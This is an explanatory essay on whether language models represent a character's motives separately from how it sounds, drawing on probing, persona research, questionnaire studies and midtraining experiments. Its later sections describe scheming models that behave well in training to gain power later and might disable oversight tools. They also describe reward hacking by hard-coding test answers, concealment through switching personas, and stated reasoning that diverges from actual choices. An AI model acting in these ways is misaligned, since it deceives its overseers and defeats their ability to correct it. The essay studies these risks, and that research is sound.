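# Can a language model's representation of what a character wants be separated from its representation of how the character sounds?

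## What do "semantic similarity" and "motivational structure" mean, and what would separating them involve?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. Much of what people write has a speaker, and predicting a speaker's next words well requires some internal record of who is talking. With enough training, a model can write in the voice of a surgeon, a pirate or a tax adviser. A character, or persona, is the speaker whose words a model produces or predicts, including that speaker's traits, beliefs and aims. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likens language models to actors or authors with a vast repertoire of characters. On this view, the helpful respondent in a chat window is another character, called the Assistant, which a chat model plays by default.

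Characters who sound alike can want different things. A doctor who wants to heal patients and a doctor who wants to fleece them can use the same vocabulary in the same reassuring tone. The question is whether a model's representation of what a character wants can change while its representation of how the character sounds stays fixed, and vice versa. The answer depends a good deal on what "sounds" and "wants" mean, and on what it would take to observe a separation inside the model.

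### From text to activations

*Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. After "so long and thanks for", it assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". To generate text, the model draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In practice it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a "large" language model, the neural network that makes the predictions has many layers and often billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

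Each token starts as a fixed list of numbers. Every layer computes a new list from the old one and the lists of the tokens before it. By the middle layers, the list for "doctor" in a horror story differs from the list for "doctor" in a leaflet about vaccination. An activation is the list a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. It typically has hundreds or thousands of entries, so one can think of it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The last layer's list determines the probabilities for the next token. If a model has inferred from a passage that the speaker is a liar, that inference must be somewhere in the activations to affect the next word.

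A direction is a line in this space along which one property varies. One simple way to find it is to subtract the average activations for texts that lack the property from the average for texts that have it. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the language model runs, to see how the output changes.

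Diera and Scherp (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* that probes capture correlations, not causality. A property can be readable from the activations even if nothing later in the network uses it. Steering pushes the activations along a chosen direction, so a specific change in the output is evidence that the output depends on something along that direction. A vague change is much weaker evidence, because a hard enough push along almost any direction will disturb the text.

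### Semantic similarity, and why opposites score high

Semantic similarity is closeness of meaning between two texts. Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *From Semantics to Style*, cite the usual definition, "the degree of semantic equivalence between two sentences", and observe that each dataset in practice settles for itself what counts as equivalent. To turn the idea into a number, researchers represent each text as a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding, and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

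cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give an example in the embeddings chapter of their textbook, representing each word by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near it. "Cherry" has the counts (442, 8, 2), "digital" has (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" has (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine is 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

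The method assumes that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea linguists formulated in the 1950s as the distributional hypothesis. It works well for separating unrelated words such as "cherry" and "computer", but badly for separating opposites. "Kind" and "cruel" both describe people, follow "she was always", and appear with "to animals" and "stepmother", so vectors that summarise their contexts will be close together. Diera and Scherp give the example of "happy" and "sad", which both occur near "person", "feeling" and "day". According to the literature review in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), later studies find the same limitation in embeddings from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

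Antonyms do differ in some of their contexts, though. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, illustrate this with "formal" and "informal". The word "issue" occurs with both, so it doesn't distinguish them, but "conception" occurs with "formal" and its synonyms, and "rumor" with "informal" and its synonyms. They used lists of known synonyms and antonyms to give more weight to distinguishing contexts like "conception" and "rumor", then ranked word pairs by cosine. A perfect ranking would score 1 for synonyms and 0 for antonyms. For adjectives, the ordinary vectors scored 0.56 for synonyms and 0.46 for antonyms, which barely separated them, while the reweighted vectors scored 0.75 and 0.36. The contrast was therefore in the data, but the many shared contexts had obscured it.

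Something similar holds inside language models. Diera and Scherp took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations (synonyms, antonyms, more general terms and more specific terms), plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put each pair into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". They trained linear probes to classify the relation from the activations, using different words for training and testing. Random guessing among the five equally common classes would be right about 20% of the time. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, antonyms were the easiest relation to identify, even though they are hard to detect with cosine similarity. The probe's accuracy was up to 0.98 for antonyms and at most 0.74 for synonyms.

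The 0.98 should be read with caution. *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (2025) reports that opposites such as "strong" and "weak" appear together significantly often, so a probe might be detecting co-occurrence rather than opposition. Still, the result is enough to show that a high cosine similarity between the activations for a kind character and a cruel one doesn't necessarily mean the model has failed to tell them apart. Cosine similarity is computed over the whole vector, and the difference that matters may be a small part of it.

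### Similar in which respect?

Whether two things are similar also depends on which aspects of them the vector records. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, when word vectors came from a window of two words on either side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale from *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. With a window of five words, the neighbours were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood". The first set are the same kind of thing as Hogwarts and the second share its topic, and there is no fact about which of these is the real similarity.

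Which literary characters count as similar also depends on the kind of similarity being measured. *Evaluating Computational Representations of Character* (Yang and Anderson, 2024) presents a benchmark based on Jane Austen's six novels, with three measures of similarity: social position, role in the plot, and comparisons that literary scholars had drawn in 43 volumes of an Austen journal. James Morland of *Northanger Abbey* resembles different characters under each measure. In social position, he is like Charles Hayter, Edward Ferrars and Robert Martin, who are also young single men of modest standing. In plot role, he is a heroine's sibling, like the reckless Lydia Bennet. The scholars compared him with Edmund Bertram, Edward Ferrars, Henry Tilney and Philip Elton. They also compared Emma Woodhouse with Lady Catherine de Bourgh because both oversee charitable work, though the two women may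 do so for different reasons.

Yang and Anderson then represented each character with five vectors, built from events, descriptions, assertions about the character and two sets of quotations, and checked whether cosine similarity recovered the groupings. The results depended heavily on which vector they used. When they used the event vectors and excluded characters from the same novel, a heroine's nearest neighbour was always another heroine, but a hero's was never another hero. Even the best of the five vectors correlated only moderately with the scholars' judgements.

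None of the three benchmarks isolates motive. The closest is the plot role of deceiver, a character such as George Wickham or John Willoughby whose lies about himself or the heroine drive events. Vectors built from quotations matched a deceiver with another deceiver 57% of the time when one software package extracted the quotations, and 0% when another did. Six deceivers are too few for strong conclusions, but the gap suggests that a similarity score for two characters means little unless we know what went into the vectors.

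Researchers have isolated manner of expression, at least for single sentences. Yamauchi and Aizawa kept two embedding models fixed and trained a small linear map on top for each of their datasets. Some datasets concerned whether texts mean the same thing, and others concerned style, such as poetic or offensive phrasing. The maps for meaning were almost interchangeable, and in one of the models their similarity scores all correlated above 0.9 with one another. For a given style, however, a map trained on any other dataset generally did much worse than the map trained for that style. This suggests that how a text sounds is not a single quantity either, so anyone claiming that motive can be separated from it has to specify which parts of the sound the experimenters held fixed.

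### Motivational structure

Motivational structure is the organisation of drives, values and priorities that produces a character's aims in particular situations. A drive is a fairly stable disposition toward certain actions or outcomes, such as a tendency to reassure people. A value is a standard for judging outcomes good or bad. Priorities determine which drive or value prevails when two conflict, as when a doctor's honest prognosis would frighten a patient. Together these produce intentions, which are the character's aims in a particular episode. Intentions lead to behaviour, which for a model means its output on a given input. If the doctor recommends a scan, the recommendation is behaviour, and the intention behind it might be to rule out a tumour or to bill an insurer. These terms describe patterns in a model's choices and don't imply that it feels desire.

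The levels are worth keeping distinct because different intentions can produce the same behaviour. The healer and the swindler will order the same scan for most of their patients, but only the swindler will order it for a patient who is healthy, well insured and easily alarmed. A test that includes no such patient cannot distinguish them. This is the main reason why researchers in the young field of model motivations study activations and interventions as well as outputs.

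A language model can represent a motive without acting on it. When it summarises *Othello*, it presumably represents Iago as wanting to ruin Othello. This is a described motive, meaning one that the model represents a character as having. An operative motive is an aim that shapes the model's own choices while it plays that character. For example, the wish to ruin a partner is operative if it leads a model playing Iago in a negotiation game to turn down a deal that would have profited both. The philosopher Iwan Williams makes a related distinction between intention-like representations and beliefs. AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* discusses, among other features, directive function, which is roughly the job of guiding action as opposed to recording how things are.

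A described motive can be the model's description of itself. *What secret goals does Claude think it has?* discusses an example from Anthropic in which Claude, prompted to reason about a secret goal, writes that it wants to manufacture large quantities of paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Anthropic finds it extremely implausible that Claude's later training would have rewarded this goal, and thinks it likelier that the underlying model picked a plausible secret for an AI character from the stories it had read. If so, the goal is part of a description and has little or no effect on what the model does. The reverse is also possible in principle, since a model could consistently favour answers that please the user while describing its character as blunt. A probe that finds a described motive has therefore not necessarily found an operative one, and many experiments on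 characters in language models measure only one of the two.

### What counts as surface

A character's motives are part of what a text means. A reader who missed that a doctor in a story cheats his patients would have misunderstood the story. If "semantics" covers everything a text means, then two characters with different motives necessarily differ in semantics, and the answer to the question as it stands is no by definition.

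The question is substantive only if "semantic" refers to surface semantics, meaning what a reader can identify in a text about a character without inferring the character's aims: topic, vocabulary, style, name and role. The boundary is somewhat blurred, because a word like "greedy" is part of a text's vocabulary and also names a motive. If an experiment describes every exploitative doctor as "greedy", it tests little more than whether the model detects that word. Conveying the motive through conduct is better, for instance by having the doctor look at the insurance form before the chart, although the model may then rely on the word "insurance" instead.

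Researchers can estimate the size of this leak with a text-encoder baseline. They train the same probe on vectors from a separate embedding model, which shows how well the text alone predicts the motive. If the probe on the language model's activations does no better, its success isn't evidence of anything beyond what a general-purpose summary of the text contains. The check is strict, because a good embedding model may also infer some motives from the text.

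### An invented example with three coordinates

Jurafsky and Martin trace the idea of describing meaning with a few labelled numbers to 1957 work by Osgood and colleagues, which rated words for pleasantness, intensity and degree of control. "Courageous" is rated (8.0, 5.5, 7.4) and "heartbreak" (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). The cosine between the two is 0.89, even though the words are far apart in pleasantness.

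A simplified model could represent each character with three numbers, one each for topic, style and motive. The numbers below are invented. Real activations contain far more numbers and come without labels.

| Character | Topic | Style | Motive | Cosine with the kind doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind doctor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Exploitative doctor | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.86 |
| Kind pirate | 0 | −2 | 1 | −0.36 |
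| Cruel pirate | 0 | −2 | −1 | −0.60 |

For the two doctors, the sum of products is 9 + 4 − 1 = 12. Both vectors have length √14, so the cosine is 12/14, or about 0.86. For the kind doctor and the kind pirate, the sum is 0 − 4 + 1 = −3 and the lengths are √14 and √5, so the cosine is about −0.36. By cosine, then, the kind doctor is close to the swindling doctor and far from the kind pirate, even though the kind doctor and the kind pirate have the same motive coordinate.

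The ranking comes from the relative size of the coordinates. Multiplying every motive value by ten lowers the cosine between the two doctors to −0.77 and raises the cosine between the kind doctor and the kind pirate to 0.89. In both versions, motive has its own coordinate, which one can change without changing the others. Cosine measures how much of the overall vector motive accounts for, not whether motive is separable.

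The example also shows how a probe can go wrong. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on only the kind doctor and the cruel pirate. Subtracting the pirate's vector from the doctor's gives the direction (3, 4, 2), which is mostly topic and style. The kind doctor scores 19 along this direction and the cruel pirate scores −10, so a threshold halfway between them, at 4.5, classifies both correctly. But the exploitative doctor scores 15 and is classified as kind, while the kind pirate scores −6 and is classified as cruel. The probe makes these errors because kindness and medicine always occurred together in its training examples. A probe trained on all four characters could use the direction (0, 0, 1) and classify them all correctly.

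### Separable in readout, in control and in learning

"Separable" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

Motive is separable in readout if probes can detect motive without also detecting surface semantics, and surface semantics without also detecting motive. A good test is to train a probe to distinguish healers from swindlers using only texts about doctors, then check whether it distinguishes kind pirates from cruel ones much more accurately than the text-encoder baseline. The flawed probe in the example fails this test.

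Separability in control means that researchers can intervene on a character's motive without changing its style, and vice versa. Steering the model along a candidate motive direction while it plays the doctor would make the doctor recommend needless operations in the same warm, clinical language. In the invented coordinates, this amounts to adding (0, 0, −2) to the kind doctor. If researchers instead pushed the style toward a pirate's, the patient would still get sound advice. Success in readout does not guarantee any of this. Diera and Scherp, for example, altered selected features of the activations and changed their probe's output, but they explicitly make no claim that the model's next-word predictions would have changed.

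Motive is separable in learning if training, which changes the model's parameters lastingly, can alter what a character wants without altering its surface semantics, or the reverse. Suppose developers train a chat model on the exploitative doctor's lines, and a user later asks it about mortgages. If the Assistant now pushes whichever loan earns it the largest commission, but sounds as it did before training and uses no medical language, it has learned the doctor's motive without the doctor's surface semantics.

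Separation in learning is probably the hardest of the three to achieve. A researcher who steers the model can choose the direction, but training makes whatever adjustment best reduces the error on the training text, and the swindler's lines are full of medical language. If the Assistant starts at (1, 0, 1) in the invented space, training that changed only its motive would take it to (1, 0, −1). Training that changed the whole character would move it toward (3, 2, −1), and its mortgage advice would begin to sound like a medical consultation.

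## Why might a character's motives be inseparable from its surface semantics?

Training on the exploitative doctor's lines might change the whole character because his vocabulary, tone and greed appear in the same sentences, and a network trained on such text may never learn to distinguish them. The wording of psychological questionnaires also predicts much of what they seem to reveal about people, which is another reason to doubt that motives can be separated from language. Some philosophers would add that a character has no motives beyond the patterns in what it says and does. On that view, a model would have no separate motives to represent.

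Some of these arguments imply full inseparability, meaning that a model cannot represent a change in what a character wants without also representing a change in how the character sounds. Others imply only a strong correlation, in which the two usually change together and separating them requires unusual text or a deliberate intervention.

### Learning characters whole

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the fullest account of how a language model might learn characters as bundles of traits, though they don't claim that the idea is new. During pre-training, a network learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, by learning to predict a vast body of text. During post-training, developers adjust the network's answers in dialogues, which refines its representation of one character, the Assistant. The Assistant's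 traits then largely determine how the finished system behaves.

Representing characters' motives helps a language model predict text. In a story that the network behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed before any post-training, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. A network needs some representation of what each of them wants to continue such a story plausibly. To continue a forum discussion, it needs to represent the participants' goals as well as their writing styles. If people who write in a certain style usually want certain things, a network will predict better by using the style as evidence of the motive.

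Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to later training. They predict that training a model to give response y to prompt x will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. In one of their examples, a model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century. Training can change a character's motives as well as its apparent beliefs. For example, training on insecure code can lead a model to express a wish to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

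The account also affects which replies developers should reward. Developers who want the Assistant to keep its instructions confidential could train it to say that it doesn't know them or that it can't disclose them. Both replies keep the instructions confidential, but Marks and colleagues predict that training it to give the false one would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

This is a good argument for a strong correlation. Whether it supports anything more depends on how complete the bundles are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training text contains 100 doctors:

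| | Honest | Exploitative |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 45 | 5 |
| Brusque | 5 | 45 |

A developer now trains the Assistant on brusque medical answers that reveal nothing about motive. If the network treats these answers as evidence about what kind of doctor the Assistant is, the probability that the doctor is exploitative rises from 50% to 90%, so a change of style has also changed the likely motive. Next, the developer adds an answer in which the brusque doctor talks a healthy patient out of an expensive scan. If honest doctors are ten times as likely as exploitative ones to do that, the odds that the doctor is honest rather than exploitative rise from 5:45 to 50:45. A second, independent example of this kind raises them to 500:45, a 92% probability of honesty. The Assistant is then brusque and probably honest, a combination that was rare in the original text.

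Enough evidence could produce a brusque, honest doctor unless that combination started with a probability of zero. Real text contains many polite swindlers and rude benefactors. Training is also messier than this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think the experimental results don't quite support strictly equating training with updating on evidence. They do point to a case where context changes what a response implies. When the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests malice, and training on it no longer produces the broad misalignment. Researchers call this inoculation prompting.

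The calculation also shows how a model could infer one trait from another while representing the two separately. It could have one direction for brusqueness and another for greed, and still have learned that brusqueness is a sign of greed. Training on brusque text would then shift both, so the traits would look inseparable during training, but a researcher could still read and steer each one individually.

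The evidence from inside models is mixed. Marks and colleagues discuss work in which Chen and others found a direction for "evil" in models' activations. The researchers broke it down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that expresses activations as sums of many components, few of which are active on any one text. The components included "psychological manipulation", "insults" and "conspiracy theories". Roughly, the first is about what a character is trying to do, the second about its manner and the third about its subject matter. Pushing activations along the whole direction would move all the components, as the bundle argument predicts. Yet the researchers did find separate components, which would be odd if the model could represent the traits only together.

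Marks and colleagues also warn that this sort of evidence may be skewed, because representations that a model keeps from pre-training may be easier for people to interpret than those it acquires in post-training. If so, researchers will mostly find familiar human traits, since their tools can detect those. They compare this to the streetlight effect, in which someone searches for lost keys where the light is good. A drive that arose in post-training and matched no human type could escape notice, and it might have no characteristic manner of speech. Studies have found some components that exist only after post-training, although in one study these made up less than 1% of the total.

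Another reason not to rely too heavily on this account is that "What sort of character would say this?" often has several reasonable answers, and it is easier to pick one after seeing the result. Careless programmers presumably write far more insecure code than malicious ones do, so the account would also have seemed to fit if the model had merely become careless. The account will be more convincing if it predicts in advance which traits occur together.

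### Questionnaires and the words in them

Psychologists often measure personality and motivation by asking people how much they agree with each sentence in a list. The sentences are called items, and a group of items meant to measure one thing is called a scale. When people who agree with one item also tend to agree with another, psychologists usually attribute both answers to the same trait or attitude.

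Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, proposed that answers to many survey items correlate simply because the items mean similar things. Anyone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will give the same rating to "Tomorrow is Tuesday" because one statement implies the other, not because of a personality trait. Someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job" for much the same reason.

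To test this, they calculated the similarity of every pair of items using two kinds of algorithm. One derived word meanings from newspapers, the business press and press releases, and the other used a lexical database compiled by linguists. They then measured how much of the variation in the correlations between people's answers these similarities explained. A second calculation also took account of which scale each item belonged to.

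| Respondents in Norway | Subject of the survey | Explained by similarity | With scale membership added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,649 people at a financial company | Leadership | 79% | 86% |
| 255 employees of a research agency | Leadership, motivation, work outcomes | 53% | 68% |
| 981 employees of the armed forces | Leadership, commitment, job satisfaction | 47% | 87% |
| 5,332 business students | Personality | 0.4% | – |

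The motivation results are the most relevant to characters. At the research agency, items about intrinsic motivation, which is roughly doing work for its own sake, had an average correlation of 0.26 with items about work effort. The algorithms' similarity scores predicted 0.24. An apparent finding about what drives people to work hard was therefore largely predictable before anyone answered a question. *Measuring the menu, not the food* discusses the concern that data of this kind may measure language instead of psychology.

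The figures depend partly on information from outside the text. The algorithms rate "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar, so their scores don't show whether two items should be positively or negatively related. For the leadership questionnaire, Arnulf and colleagues used leadership theory to decide which pairs should have a negative sign.

The same problem could easily arise with a language model. If a model fills in a personality questionnaire many times and its answers group into the familiar human traits, the cause might be an organised set of dispositions in the character, or just that the items within each trait are near-paraphrases of each other.

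But in 2014 the semantic explanation failed on the personality test, the survey closest to the structure of a character. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this, because designers of such tests try to avoid items that merely restate one another. Later embedding models do much better, though the improvement depends on the model. For 50 items covering the Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* reports a correlation of 0.20 between the semantic and human patterns with BERT, an older language model, and 0.67 with a large GPT embedding model. *semanticfa* (2026) obtained 0.46 using answers from 874,434 people. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) report an average correlation of 0.64 for relationships between items, ignoring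 their sign, in data that their method had not been fitted to.

When squared, the correlations of 0.46, 0.64 and 0.67 correspond to about 21%, 41% and 45% of the variation, which can be compared with the percentages in the table. Wording therefore does matter for personality scales, but even good embeddings leave more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise.

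Some of the mismatch between how items are worded and how people answer them is systematic. When *semanticfa* grouped the items by similarity of wording, most of the extraversion items and five of the agreeableness items were mixed together in two groups, although the two traits were separate in people's answers. Descriptions of liking company and being kind are evidently worded alike, yet plenty of people have one trait without the other. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, which extracted the structure of personality from how language models treat adjectives, recovered neuroticism and openness only weakly and inconsistently.

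Language models can also go beyond similarity of wording. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) tested whether models that drew on Big Five items could reproduce the correlations among a range of other psychological scales in people. The correlations in the models' predictions accounted for more than 89% of the variation in the human ones, substantially more than semantic similarity did. The models had evidently learned something about which traits go together in people. But a model could know this about people in general without giving the characters it plays any such structure.

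The measurement argument also has a more basic limit, which is that questionnaire items *name* attitudes and motives. "I like to work here" and "I do not want to quit this job" are similar partly because they describe the same desire, so their similarity isn't purely a matter of surface semantics. The studies show that descriptions of motives have a structure that predicts people's answers, but not that a person's motives follow from topic, vocabulary or tone.

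Even a perfect match between wording and answers would have two possible explanations. People might simply be answering consistently, as Arnulf and colleagues suggest, or the language of personality might resemble people because people shaped it. The second explanation is the lexical hypothesis, which holds that the most important human tendencies become encoded in words. *SEMbeddings* describes the similarities among such words as a partial mirror of the underlying behaviour, and notes that text cannot directly reveal the social, environmental and genetic causes that also make answers correlate. Under either explanation, the argument establishes a correlation and gives researchers a good reason to compare any probe for motive with a text-encoder baseline.

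### Are there motives apart from the text?

A sceptic could accept that traits don't have to come in bundles and still think the question is misconceived, because a character in a novel has no mind apart from the text. If the text leaves open whether the doctor ordered a scan out of concern or greed, there is no further fact about what he wanted. On this view, his motives are a summary of regularities in the text, so they can't be separated from those regularities.

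A more careful version of this view draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance toward a system treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will act accordingly. For example, a chess player can predict that a computer opponent will protect its queen without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett thought that when such predictions work reliably, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. Philosophers call views like this interpretationism.

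Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to language models. According to the summary in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Goldstein and Lederman propose that we should attribute desires to chat models if doing so predicts the models' behaviour well and remains simple enough to use. They attribute desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus any goals that the prompt supplies. On this view, these attributions can be true even if nobody finds a desire inside the network.

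Interpretationism holds that motives are patterns in behaviour, so two characters cannot differ in motive unless they would behave differently in some situation. This makes motives fully inseparable from behaviour, but behaviour covers much more than surface semantics. An interpretationist would attribute different desires to the healer and the swindler, who sound alike, because only the swindler orders needless scans. What they would do across many situations determines their motives, while a reader can identify their topic and style from a single page.

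The comparison with a novel also fails here, because a novel's doctor never meets another patient, whereas a researcher can have a model continue the doctor's story with any patient they invent. There are facts about what the model would write, or at least about how probable each continuation is. Deflation therefore threatens the claim that motives are something beyond conduct, but not the claim that motives can vary independently of how a character sounds.

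A character's motive could be a real pattern in a model's outputs without any one direction in the activations corresponding to it, just as a chess program can favour early queen moves without containing a rule that mentions them. Representationalists, who think that having a desire requires an internal state with the right role, want evidence of such a state. For them, whether we can read out and control a motive separately from how the character sounds is an open empirical question, which no argument about the meaning of "motive" can settle.

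Some evidence suggests that aims can exist inside a model before the text expresses them. Beckmann and Butlin discuss an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote one ending in "rabbit". A component representing "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, and then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Rhyming is a modest aim and concerns wording, so the experiment provides little evidence about motives such as greed or kindness. But it does show that an aim can be more than a pattern that readers find in finished text.

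Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment that tests the sceptic's claim more directly. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. As a model writes, it reuses stored intermediate results from earlier tokens. The researchers left the conversation's text unchanged but altered the stored results for the model's own past replies, pushing them back toward the ordinary Assistant. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. On 12 further questions about experience, morality and safety, the edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 (the Assistant) to 9 (the conscious character).

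The text was identical in both conditions, so the text alone did not determine which character replied. The results come from one model and one type of conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary. The edit also changed the whole character, including its self-description and views. This is therefore evidence against the idea that a character is nothing but its text so far, but it does not show that anyone could have changed the motives alone.

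### Whose motives are they?

If a conversation reveals a motive, something must have that motive. One candidate is the model, meaning the network with its fixed parameters, but no simple set of desires predicts what it does, because the same model can play a physician in one conversation and a villain in another. Another view is that there is no individual at all, because the model is a simulator and its characters are too fleeting and numerous to count as individuals.

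Beckmann and Butlin think three candidates for the mind are stronger. On the virtual instance view, the mind is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whichever computers it runs on. On the instance-persona view, it is the part of a conversation in which one stable character is active. On the model-persona view, it is the machinery in the model that produces a given character whenever that character appears, so many conversations can share one mind. They argue that none of the three can be easily dismissed, and they leave the choice open.

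The choice between the virtual instance view and the instance-persona view changes how one would describe a successful separation. If the kind doctor starts selling needless operations halfway through a conversation, in the same gentle voice, then on the virtual instance view one mind has changed its motives and kept its manner. On the instance-persona view, a sufficiently thorough change of values ends one mind and starts another that sounds the same. On both views, the model has represented two sets of motives in one voice, which is all that separability requires. This holds even if one concludes that a character's motives cannot change because the instance-persona view makes values essential to who the character is.

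A motive might also belong to none of the characters. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the source of all goal-directed behaviour in a chat system, and describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no goals. An intermediate possibility is that the network contains what they call a router, a simple mechanism that selects which character speaks. If developers trained a system to hold users' attention, the router might learn to select whichever character keeps a given user talking, even if none of the characters cared about attention.

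They illustrate the router with a case of deception. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is sincere, so a probe for dishonesty in the current character might find nothing, even though the system as a whole is concealing what it knows. This kind of drive would be about as separate from surface semantics as a motive could be, because it would not be tied to any character's vocabulary or tone, but it would not be a character's motive either.

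Marks and colleagues report a result that is hard to interpret. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written in the user's voice, that offered it one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the outcome, and the model had to continue it. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Before post-training, the model typically put both outcomes near 50%.

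So a preference the model shows as the Assistant also affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The network itself may have acquired the preference, or the Assistant's traits may leak into whatever else the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the result decides between these explanations. In either case, the preference appeared without the Assistant's usual role, but it is harder to tell from a one-word continuation whether it also appeared without the Assistant's style.

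## Why might motives be partly independent of surface semantics?

Height and weight are partly independent in people, since tall people tend to be heavier but many are thin. A language model's representations of a character's motive and manner could be related in the same way, so that they usually change together but one can change without the other. Several arguments support this, and some establish more than others.

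### What training examples leave open

Two systems can behave alike on nearly every ordinary input while pursuing different aims, as the healer and the swindler do. Their behavior then fits more than one hypothesis about their aims, a problem called underdetermination. The same problem arises in training, because the examples developers use may fit several motives equally well.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a case in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. A language model acts as a dispatcher who reads about five trading ships and picks one for a route. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the charter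 and profit later favoured different ships, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

The example decisions used in the final training had the same topic and format for both copies, so their surface semantics can't explain the difference between the copies. That difference came from the earlier documents, which differed in topic and vocabulary. The experiment therefore separates motive from the wording of the example decisions, but not from the wording of the earlier documents.

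The behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in 2025, applies similar reasoning to more capable systems. According to a follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, training selects among cognitive patterns, which are roughly the internal mechanisms that drive a system's actions. The patterns most likely to survive are those whose actions during training cause training to keep them. Several kinds of motive meet that condition. A fitness-seeker wants whatever gets it selected, or something close to it, such as reward. A schemer has a different long-term goal and behaves well in training so that it will have power later. A kludge is a collection of narrow aims that happened to score well, such as flattering users or hard-coding the answers to software tests.

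If hard-coding the answers earns the most reward, the schemer, the fitness-seeker and the kludge will all do it during training. Their behaviour diverges once people start using the system. The schemer might disable the tools that humans use to oversee it, and the fitness-seeker would look for new ways to score well. The kludge would be unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. The post's author acknowledges that the post's model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motives, and assumes that training has a single best behaviour.

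The weakness of this argument is that it concerns what an observer can infer. Two motives may both fit a network's behavior even if the network has no separate representation of either. It may have learned a set of habits with no general aim behind them, and some of the dispatcher results look like that. In one experiment, Baines and colleagues trained models on decisions that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two missing rules 53% of the time if it had read the charter documents, compared with 19% if it had read unrelated text. A dispatcher who cared about the charter itself would presumably have followed them more often.

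The motive was also fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter-trained model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. Its answers in ordinary chat still showed knowledge of the rules and stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before. In a variant that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of example answers, a model's written reasoning often included ideas from the charter, sometimes quoted word for word, but the model then chose profit anyway. What these models wrote about the charter was evidently a poor guide to their choices. These results separate a described motive from conduct, but the conduct came from one narrow task, and a habit specific to that task would explain it as well as a change in what the character wants.

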